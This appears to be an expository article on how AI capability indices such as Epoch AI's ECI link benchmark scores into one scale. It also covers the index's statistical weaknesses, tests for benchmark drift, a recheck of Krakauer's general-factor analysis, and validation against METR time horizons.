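The scores can't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every capability C and difficulty D leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope α leaves α(C − D) unchanged. These versions all predict the same scores, so researchers have to choose one. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate: 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes.

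On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The researchers acknowledge that such figures mean little by themselves and suggest comparing them with a familiar difference, such as the gap between these two models. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is above GPT-4 by about half that gap.

The equation fits the scores fairly well, accounting for 86% of their variance with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. But a straight line with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 100% fits just as well as the equation's S-shaped curve. The two differ most at extreme scores. On the S-shaped curve, rising from 98% to 99.5% takes more than 20 times as much extra capability as rising from 50% to 51.5%, while on the straight line both take the same amount. The estimated lead of a model that has nearly solved a benchmark therefore depends partly on which curve is chosen, and the data give little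 basis for choosing.

The results were less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. The researchers refitted the scale 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. In the original fit, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and most refits gave a rate between 0.43 and 0.64.

Linking can also pass on errors caused by specialised models, such as the Claude models, which are relatively strong in coding. Suppose most of the models that had taken both the older tests and a new coding test were Claude models. Their strong results would make the new test look easier than it is. A model from another company linked to the scale mainly through that test would then get a capability estimate that is too low.

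### The public index and its refits

The ECI applies this method to a growing collection of results. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit on the paper's scale equals 20 / 0.84, or about 24 ECI points. GPT-4 would then score 125, close to the 125.7 that Epoch AI gave it in an early version of the index, which used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

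Before fitting the equation, Epoch AI adjusts scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero (*Included benchmarks*). On a test with four options, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. The equation needs scores between 0 and 100%, so it can't use benchmarks that rate models through head-to-head contests, as chess ratings do for players.

Unlike an average, the ECI can keep old benchmarks after the leading models have solved them. It still includes HellaSwag, GSM8K and MMLU. These provide almost no information about the newest models, but they show how older models compare with one another and help connect them to later ones. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI left out models from before 2023 because it had too few scores for them and the noisy estimates could mislead.

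Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as results come in, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. OpenAI's o3 rose from an ECI of about 144 in the early version to 147.1 by September 2026. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition, so the gap between the two models fell from about 6 points to 3, although neither model had changed. The value for o1-mini hardly moved. The early version listed each reasoning setting separately, whereas the later one has a single entry for o3, which may explain part of o3's rise.

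These shifts are a smaller problem than the breaks in the Intelligence Index because every model in a given version of the ECI is on the same scale. Models such as o3 and GPT-5 can be compared within either version but not across versions, so anyone who quotes an ECI value should give its date. Epoch AI has planned to keep the anchors as it adds benchmarks, but has left open the possibility of changing them.

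### Weak links

A benchmark measures capability precisely only when models score near the middle of its range. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of the ECI and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult maths problems. A score of 50% would imply an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4. The curve relating score to ECI is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty in the ECI.

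A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of ability it can measure well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near 145, but WeirdML still gives some information about a model at 165, which would score about 98% on ARC-AGI.

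Very hard new benchmarks have the opposite problem, because most models score close to 0%. A model that scores 2% is well below the benchmark's difficulty, but the score alone doesn't show how far below, because the distance depends on the slope. In the units of the worked example, it is 3.9 if the slope is 1 and only about 1.9 if the slope is 2. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The capability estimate for the first model to do well on such a benchmark may then be too high, particularly if the model has already saturated the older benchmarks that could correct it.

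A shortage of hard tests affects the strongest models most. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the error bars were large because most benchmarks were too easy for the model. The link between Anthropic's internal data and the public data was also weak, because few models and tests appeared in both.

Requiring a minimum number of scores helps exclude the least reliable estimates. When Ho and colleagues accepted models with fewer scores, the overall results changed little, but more models had estimates implausibly far above or below the others. Even four scores give little information about a model's ability if they are all 99%, so Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after the correction for guessing, are between 10% and 90%. Once a model qualifies, its scores outside that range are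 kept too.

Another weakness is that the estimate depends on what counts as one benchmark. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit treats them as two tests and gives the same questions about twice the weight. For example, suppose a model has taken three equally informative benchmarks. Two imply a capability of 2 and the third implies 3, so the combined estimate is about 2.33. If the third benchmark is split, two results imply 2 and two imply 3, so the estimate rises to 2.5 even though the model has answered no new questions.

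This can happen even if nobody deliberately splits a benchmark. The ECI includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, as well as OSWorld and its successor OSWorld 2.0, which test whether a model can operate a computer. Although the newer tests differ from the older ones, a model that is especially good at either kind of task gets credit for it twice. The same problem arises when overlapping benchmarks inflate a general factor.

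Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the equation to individual questions, as item response theory usually does. Splitting a benchmark then changes nothing, because the questions remain the same. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question, and requiring them would have made the collection of benchmarks much narrower. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses individual questions for a smaller index that combines several sets of maths problems. But without some correction, a benchmark like MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, would far outweigh one with 40.

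### The Bayesian update

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it estimates the ECI but kept the same equation. Emilia Álvarez and Barry (2026) give two reasons for the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculated each model's error bar by moving its capability away from the best estimate until the total error of the fit rose by 5%. A wide bar meant that the data left the model's capability uncertain, but the 5% threshold was arbitrary, and the bars didn't show how likely the true value was to lie inside them.

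The Bayesian method produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, with more plausible sets appearing more often. A model's published ECI is the average of its values across all the sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of those values.

Two models can be compared by counting the sets in which one is ahead of the other. If model A is ahead of model B in 80% of them, there is an 80% probability that A is more capable, provided the equation and its other assumptions are right. Checking whether their error bars overlap is a poor substitute, because the two values can share an error. If both models owe their positions mainly to the same hard benchmark and the fit has overestimated its difficulty, both values are too high by a similar amount, but their order is unaffected.

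In the new method, Epoch AI also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so a model's result on a noisier benchmark has less influence on its ECI. Ordinary least squares treats a 10-point miss the same way on every benchmark. The expected noise also shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically miss by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, they should miss by 6 points at 90% and 2 at 99%.

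Intervals published before the change show roughly how uncertain the values are. In September 2026, the 90% interval for o3 ran from 145.3 to 148.5, and the one for o1-mini ran from 133.0 to 138.0. The interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, was wider, from 151.5 to 158.4 around an estimate of 154.0. It extended almost twice as far upwards as downwards, as expected for a model near the top of the scale, because many tests can show that it is better than older models but few can show how much better.

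These intervals are 3 to 7 points wide. The best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the intervals span roughly three to six months of progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. If these scores were similarly uncertain, a 2-point gap was too small to establish which model was better without a direct comparison.

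The two anchor models have no error bars because their values are fixed at 130 and 150 in every set. Any uncertainty about the distance between them therefore shows up in the other models' intervals, especially those of models far outside the anchors' range. If the fit underestimates that distance by 5%, a model that should score 166 will score about 168. This error will grow as new models move further above GPT-5, unless Epoch AI replaces it as the upper anchor.

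The intervals also leave out some important sources of error. They depend on which benchmarks are in the collection, and they are calculated as if one number were enough to describe a model. Splitting a benchmark in two would still give its questions extra weight, and it would also narrow the interval without adding evidence.

The switch to a Bayesian method created a new problem with scores of exactly 0% or 100%, because the beta distribution it uses to describe noise excludes both values. Epoch AI therefore counts 100% as 99.9% and 0% as 0.1%. Two weeks after the switch, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised the index for depending on this choice.

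The choice of cut-off could affect a model's position on the index. Given the slope of ARC-AGI's curve, a score of 99% alone would place a model 22 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% would place it 33 points above. The model's other scores and the allowance for noise reduce this effect but don't remove it. The old method was barely affected, because changing a score from 99.9% to 99% changes the error by less than one percentage point. The cut-off matters most for models with several perfect scores and few results in the middle range. Recalculating the index with a cut-off of 99% would show how much their positions depend on it.

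## Checking that the scale means the same for old and new models

Linking gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, which apply to every model tested on it, whether the model came out in 2023 or 2026. This works only if two models of equal ability have the same expected score on a benchmark, even if they belong to different generations. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Individual scores can still vary by chance, but the condition fails if newer models systematically score higher or lower than equally able older ones.

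Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 in the linking equation. An older model with an ability of 1 should score 73%. A newer model has the same ability, but its developer trained it on many similar questions, which raises its score as much as an extra 0.5 of ability would. It scores 82%, and the equation gives it an ability of 1.5.

Linking can pass this error on to later models. If models like this one connect the old benchmark to a harder new one, every later model that joins the scale through the new benchmark is also placed 0.5 too high, even if its developer did nothing to prepare it. That is about eleven months of progress on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where the best models gained 0.55 units a year.

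*Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests for AI, holds that nobody can claim invariance for a benchmark like MMLU, because developers fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions may raise its score, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had increased. The paper still accepts MMLU as a way to rank models on its particular questions. These differences in fine-tuning are a good reason to expect violations of invariance, but researchers need to test for them to learn how large they are.

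### Testing benchmarks for drift

The standard test matches test-takers from two groups on overall ability and checks whether one group does better on a particular question. If it does, the question shows differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used this method to compare how benchmark questions work for language models in English and in other languages. On average, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a multilingual set of maths problems, and 31.8% of those in MMLU worked differently from the English versions. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change a model's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points if that chance started at 50%. The groups here are languages, so the result doesn't measure drift over time, but it shows that differences in how questions work between groups can be large.

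Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested a capability scale for drift between generations of models. Zhu built the scale from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen. Ten of the benchmarks, called anchors, had enough scores from models on both sides of July 2024 to connect the generations. For each anchor, Zhu let the difficulty differ between groups of models and checked whether the fit improved by more than chance would explain. Scores bunch together near a benchmark's ceiling, which can falsely suggest a difference in difficulty, so Zhu counted only differences that remained after correcting for this.

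Zhu had planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark, because only the later ones could have trained on its questions. But seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, which leaves almost no earlier models to compare. A comparison by calendar year was possible for nine anchors, and six of them failed: MMLU, WinoGrande, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag, GSM8K and the ARC science questions. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so would other changes between years, including the spread of training on the test task.

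The remaining four anchors are not clearly sound either. Zhu's appendix shows that WeirdML, METR Time Horizons and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, all failed the before-and-after comparison, which was possible only for these three. MATH Level 5, the hardest part of MATH, was the only anchor that failed neither comparison, but it could be tested only by calendar year and passed narrowly (p = 0.059).

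This kind of test can find a benchmark that has shifted relative to the others, but it can't detect a shift they all share, because the ability estimates come from the same benchmarks. If developers had prepared equally for every benchmark, newer models would simply look more able.

Ho and colleagues looked for the effects of preparation in another way. Among benchmarks created since 2024, they compared nine on which at least one major developer had published a score with ten on which none had. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks gave a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about recent benchmarks, but the comparison didn't include any of the six anchors that Zhu flagged by calendar year,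 because they all came out before 2024.

### Krakauer's four periods

Invariance also requires each benchmark to relate to the general factor in the same way in every generation of models. Krakauer tried to track this relation over time using the incomplete table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to correlate every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96.

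The main analysis used five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the coding test HumanEval) and the 19 models with scores on all of them. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores, with GSM8K the lowest and GPQA Diamond the highest. After Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over release date from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive.

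These figures are good evidence that models which are strong for their date on one of these benchmarks tend to be strong on the others. But removing the trend weakened the correlations more than the paper suggests. The paper compares the average correlation after the trend was removed, 0.71, with an average of 0.82 from a larger set of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks in this analysis, a first component that explains 90% of the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before the trend was removed.

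Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis in each, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Second eigenvalue, published | Second eigenvalue, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
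| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer concludes that the general factor rose and then fell. All the scores improved together while every developer was building larger models in much the same way. The factor weakened once developers specialised and released reasoning models.

### Rechecking the decline

The recalculated column and the checks below do not come from Krakauer's paper, although they use only its published figures.

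The published eigenvalues for the last period can't be right. Four standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 4, so a first component that explains 64% of it has an eigenvalue of 2.56. Adding the published second eigenvalue of 1.88 gives 4.44, which is more than the total. The likely cause is a mismatch in the formulas. If the software divides by n (the number of models) when it standardises the scores, but by n − 1 when it calculates their covariances, every eigenvalue is too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three models and 1.33 for four.

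Undoing this inflation gives second eigenvalues of 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which match the paper's appendix. The paper treats a second eigenvalue above 1 as a sign of a second factor. For the three-model period, the corrected value falls below that threshold, from 1.24 to 0.83. In the last period it stays above, at 1.41. The percentages don't change, because the inflation raises all the eigenvalues in the same proportion.

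A bigger problem is that the last period contains only four models. In a sample that small, unrelated benchmarks correlate strongly by chance, and their first component would explain between 50% and 71% of the variance on average. A figure of 64% is therefore compatible with no general factor. It is also compatible with a factor as strong as before, because the 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.43 among four models runs from about −0.90 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm a second factor.

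The paper relies more on the earlier fall. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance drops from 92% to 77%, which Krakauer calls real divergence between models. The paper's significance tests show that each period has a general component, but none of them tests whether its strength changed. The two percentages imply average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. For any one pair of benchmarks, with only seven models in each period, that difference is less than one standard error. Averaging over all ten pairs reduces the error only somewhat, because the same few models supply every pair.

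Even if the correlations really fell, the models may not have become more specialised. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores near the maximum vary less, which lowers correlations.

Krakauer infers trade-offs from correlations between the remainders left after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, but the average of all ten, −0.24, is no evidence of trade-offs, because nearly equal loadings force it close to −0.25. If K remainders have equal variances and each pair correlates at r, the variance of their sum is proportional to K + K(K − 1)r. The sum is always about zero here, so r must be about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for K = 5.

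The correlations vary widely around that average. After the removal, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. But these correlations cover only the tenth of the variance that the first component leaves unexplained, and the −0.80 lowers the original correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond by only about 0.08. With just the date trend removed, those two benchmarks correlate at +0.47, so a model that was unusually good at GSM8K for its date tended to be better at GPQA Diamond too, rather than worse. That correlation is still well below the 0.86 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and the 0.90 between GSM8K and HumanEval, so the two pairs may be real clusters.

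Krakauer also reports that the general factor "rotated". The weights in the first component define a direction. Krakauer added models in order of release and measured how far this direction turned each time. Adding DeepSeek V3 produced the largest turn, 6.4 degrees. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the meaning of general intelligence in models changed once reasoning and tools arrived.

A turn of 6.4 degrees is small. It could, for instance, raise one benchmark's weight from 0.45 to 0.54 and lower the other four to 0.42. Because these benchmarks correlate so strongly, total scores under the old and new weights would correlate above 0.999. The cause is also doubtful, because DeepSeek V3 is a conventional model and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had entered the sample earlier with a smaller effect. When Krakauer dropped one model at a time from the full sample, removing DeepSeek V3 turned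 the direction by 5.6 degrees and removing GPT-4 turned it by 3.4. The rotation therefore reflects how much a single model can influence a sample of 19.

### Order and distance

Even if every benchmark were invariant, a scale could put models in the right order and still get the distances between them wrong. Suppose the best models of three successive years have abilities of 1, 2 and 3. Replacing each number x with eˣ gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The order is the same, but the yearly gains are now 4.7 and 12.7, so steady progress has become accelerating progress. Taking logarithms of the original numbers would instead make progress slow down. Any claim about the speed of progress therefore needs a reason to prefer one spacing.

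Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend should mean faster progress. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not change linearly with ECI points.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes that the index can support conclusions based on the distances between models' scores. Those distances come from the S-shaped curve in the linking equation, much as the distances between IQ scores come from the decision to fit them to a bell curve. The equation also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Educational testers have the same problem when they join tests for different ages into one scale, because children's progress through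 school can appear to speed up or slow down depending on the method.

Epoch AI's claim means that, on any one benchmark, a given rise in the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, wherever the rise starts. With Epoch AI's published slopes, a ten-point rise multiplies the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML. But equal changes in the odds of success on a benchmark need not be equal changes in ability.

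The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of curve. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. On the S-shaped curve, with a slope of 1, they gain about one unit each year. On a straight line, which fits Ho and colleagues' data equally well, the gains are 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, which looks like a slowdown. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this difference, because most models then have some scores in the middle, where the two curves are similar. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would leave the broad trend much the same and mostly affect the gaps between individual models.

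The kind of measure makes a much larger difference. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of this horizon rises linearly with their capability estimates. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. The same models' steady progress on the ECI is therefore exponential when measured by time horizon.

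Lewis uses two versions of Anthropic's Claude to show why hours are a strange unit of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, this update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings. The logarithmic reading seems more sensible, but it depends on a judgement about what "ability" should mean, which can't be made from the measurements alone.

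Some comparisons stay the same however the scale is stretched. If one company's best model reaches a given level in March and a rival's reaches it in September, the rival is six months behind at that level, whatever number the level has. A lead in months is therefore safer to report than a lead in points, although the benchmarks must still work the same way for both companies' models.

### The same ranking with different distances

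Zhu's audit shows how much the distances can matter in practice. Zhu found that six of the ten anchor benchmarks worked differently for models from different years, and rebuilt the capability scale without them. For the 496 models with prices, rankings on the two versions of the scale correlated at 0.998, so checking only the rankings would have suggested that the six benchmarks made no difference.

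The price index did change. It estimates how fast the price of a fixed level of capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026, so it depends on how far apart models are in capability. Zhu calculated it in three ways, each handling the uncertainty in each model's capability differently. The rates below are yearly falls in the logarithm of the price.

| Treatment of each capability estimate | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
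|---|---|---|---|
| Taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Pulled towards a typical value if imprecise | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Drawn at random from its plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

Removing the six anchors changes the fall in price from 59% a year to 32% if the estimates are treated as exact. Zhu had chosen in advance to use random draws instead, and with that method the difference could be zero. Zhu doesn't know which method is correct, so the evidence for a large effect is good but not conclusive.

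The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the period on both versions of the scale, but the estimated price of extra capability was lower on the new one. When capability is treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much on the original scale and 1.6 times as much on the new one. The same rise in average capability was therefore worth much less on the new scale.

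Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference. With only four anchors left, the link between old and new benchmarks is weaker, which could change the distances by itself. The six excluded benchmarks also include all the broad tests of knowledge and common sense, while the remaining four consist of maths, programming and machine-learning tasks, so the new scale may measure a somewhat different mixture of abilities.

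### Detecting an acceleration

A sudden speed-up in AI progress is one of the main things people hope a long-running scale will reveal. Ho and colleagues tested whether theirs could do this using simulated data in which they knew whether progress had sped up. In a typical simulation, 600 models and 30 benchmarks appeared between 2020 and 2030, and each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. From 2027, the models' abilities rose twice as fast. They estimated these abilities from the simulated scores and fitted two straight lines to the estimates for the best models, letting the data determine where the lines met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

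With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If there were a one-in-five chance that progress had really accelerated, and the method never missed a real case, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

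In the real data, the lines met in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before that and by 0.689 after, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. In ECI points, the rate rose from about 8 a year to about 16. Ho and colleagues note that METR had found a similar change, with the doubling time of its time horizon shortening from seven months to four in 2024.

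The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two measures were independent, but Lewis suggests that they may share a flaw. Around when reasoning models arrived, benchmark designers began producing many more tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. This change in the tests can make models seem to improve faster even if they don't. Suppose models' knowledge improves steadily by 1 unit a year and their reasoning by 3. An index that is three-quarters knowledge and one-quarter reasoning rises by 1.5 a year. If the proportions are reversed, it rises by 2.5, and progress seems to have sped up by two-thirds.

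In the ECI data, Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, as expected if they suit the newer models better. METR's measure similarly combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and the acceleration begins at about the point where models have mastered the short ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose content didn't shift in this way, showed no acceleration. Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case the equation would handle their steeper slopes correctly.

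A smooth stretching of the scale would produce a gradual curve, so it can't explain a sharp break in the trend's slope. The break must come from either a real change in progress or a mismatch where the old and new tests join. We can't tell which from the timing. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, but the date of the break is uncertain because there are so few leading models. Running models from 2023 to 2025 on one fixed set of new questions, some easy enough for the oldest models and some hard enough for the newest, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the break still appeared, a change of benchmarks couldn't be the cause.

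## Testing the factor against results it was not built from

A scale can treat old and new models alike and still fail to predict how they will do on anything outside its benchmarks. Researchers test for this by comparing the scale with results that were not used to build it. Psychologists usually check reliability first, meaning whether a second measurement would give much the same score. They then check that the score agrees with other measures of the same thing and differs from measures of other things. Next they use the score to predict new results, and finally they check whether simpler predictors would have done as well.

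Reliability comes first because it limits how strongly the index can be expected to correlate with an outside result. Rearranging Spearman's correction for measurement error shows that the expected correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the index has a reliability of 0.85 and the outside result has a reliability of 0.70, the limit is √(0.85 × 0.70), or about 0.77, even if the two things being measured are perfectly related.

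### How reliable a ranking is

*AI Cartography* analyzed the scores of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard using generalizability theory, which divides the variance in scores among its sources. It grouped the models by architecture, contributor (roughly, who submitted them) and deployment type, such as chat models or merges. The published shares of variance can be added up as follows.

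| Source of differences in scores | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some benchmarks are harder than others | 43% |
| Some groups of models do better on all benchmarks | 27% |
| Some groups do better on particular benchmarks | 15% |
| Everything else, including chance | 15% |

The 43% from benchmark difficulty doesn't affect rankings, because a hard benchmark is hard for every model. About half of the remaining 57% comes from differences between groups that hold across benchmarks, and a quarter comes from group differences that vary by benchmark. The last quarter mixes real differences between models in the same group with chance error, because the study has no separate term for an individual model's ability.

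The paper doesn't convert these shares into a reliability for the leaderboard average, but we can use them to estimate a rough range. Averaging six benchmarks divides the benchmark-specific variance by six. If the whole remainder is chance, the reliability is 27 / (27 + 30/6), or about 0.85. If it is all ability, the reliability is about 0.94. The range for a single benchmark is 0.48 to 0.74, which is a good reason to average. These figures apply to a sample with a very wide range of ability, where about 40% of the variance is linked to model size. Among models of similar size, the reliability would be lower.

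Contributor alone accounts for 9% of the variance, more than architecture (4%) and deployment type (2%) together. Contributors differ in their training data and methods, so this variance is not random noise, and it is a problem only when comparing architectures.

Rankings are least reliable at the top, where people care about them most. *AI Cartography* re-ranked the models by their general factor scores, and the new order correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group. The paper attributes this to noise, but some of the reshuffling must come from a slight difference in what the two rankings measure. The general factor leaves out skills specific to one benchmark, such as following instructions, that count toward the leaderboard average.

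The general factor is more consistently related to model size than the raw scores are. For raw scores, the effect of size varied between groups of models by almost as much as its average strength, giving it a reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.97 for the general factor. The gap is large, but its exact size means little because the two reliabilities were calculated somewhat differently.

### Agreement with METR's time horizons

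The best-known comparison with an outside measure uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 research and software tasks. A task's length is the time it took skilled people who knew the field but not the particular task.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability score could predict these horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85).

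Most single benchmarks predicted METR's time horizons less well than the combined score did. GPQA Diamond reached an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon, which is odd because it tests software repair and METR's tasks are largely software tasks. Six benchmarks beat the combined score, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each of the six shared at most 13 models with METR, about half as many as the combined score did.

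The combined score therefore covered roughly 26 models, about ten of them in the test group. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. With ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.69 to 0.98, so the true R² could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.96. The capability score clearly correlates with the time horizon, but its lead over GPQA Diamond could easily be due to chance.

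Another problem is that repeating the comparison with today's ECI would be partly circular, because Epoch AI now lists METR Time Horizons among the 59 benchmarks used to calculate the index. Including one benchmark among many has a modest but not negligible effect. Even an average of ten unrelated scores would correlate at 0.32 with each of them. Circularity doesn't guarantee a high correlation, though, since Epoch AI found correlations from 0.46 to 0.96 between the index and 15 of its own inputs. Refitting the index without METR's data before making the comparison would remove the circularity.

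Forecasting a horizon before anyone has measured it would be a stricter test than splitting existing models at random. Such forecasts already exist. abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* takes values for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 from a plot of Anthropic's internal version of the index and converts them into time horizons.

### Taking out the release date

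Newer models have both higher capability scores and longer time horizons, so pooling models from several years inflates this correlation too. The release-date check removes this shared trend. If the index and the outside measure correlate with each other at r, and each correlates with release date at d, the correlation that remains after controlling for date is

(r − d²) / (1 − d²).

Suppose that r is 0.92, as in the comparison with METR, and that d is 0.85. Then d² is 0.7225, and the remaining correlation is 0.1975 / 0.2775, or about 0.71, so the index still separates the better models of a given year from the worse ones. If d is 0.95 instead, d² is 0.9025 and the remaining correlation is 0.0175 / 0.0975, or about 0.18, which means that nearly all the agreement comes from the models' release dates.

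Both values of d are illustrative. In Zhu's sample of models from Artificial Analysis, release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor, so d for the index was about 0.71. If the horizon had the same d, the remaining correlation would be 0.84. But METR has concentrated on models that were among the best at release. Such models tend to lie close to the trend, so the true d for its sample is probably higher.

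With so few models, the check is also unreliable when d is high. At a d of 0.95, raising r from 0.92 to 0.94 more than doubles the remaining correlation, from 0.18 to 0.38, even though that change in r is far smaller than the sampling error. It is better to collect more models released within a few months of one another, where there is little trend to remove.

### Problems with the yardstick

An index can disagree with time horizons because the horizons are wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift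 them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same amount would leave the correlation with an index unchanged, but it would make any conversion from index points to hours wrong.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If that is right, a perfect linear fit between a capability index and the logarithm of the time horizon would count against the index.

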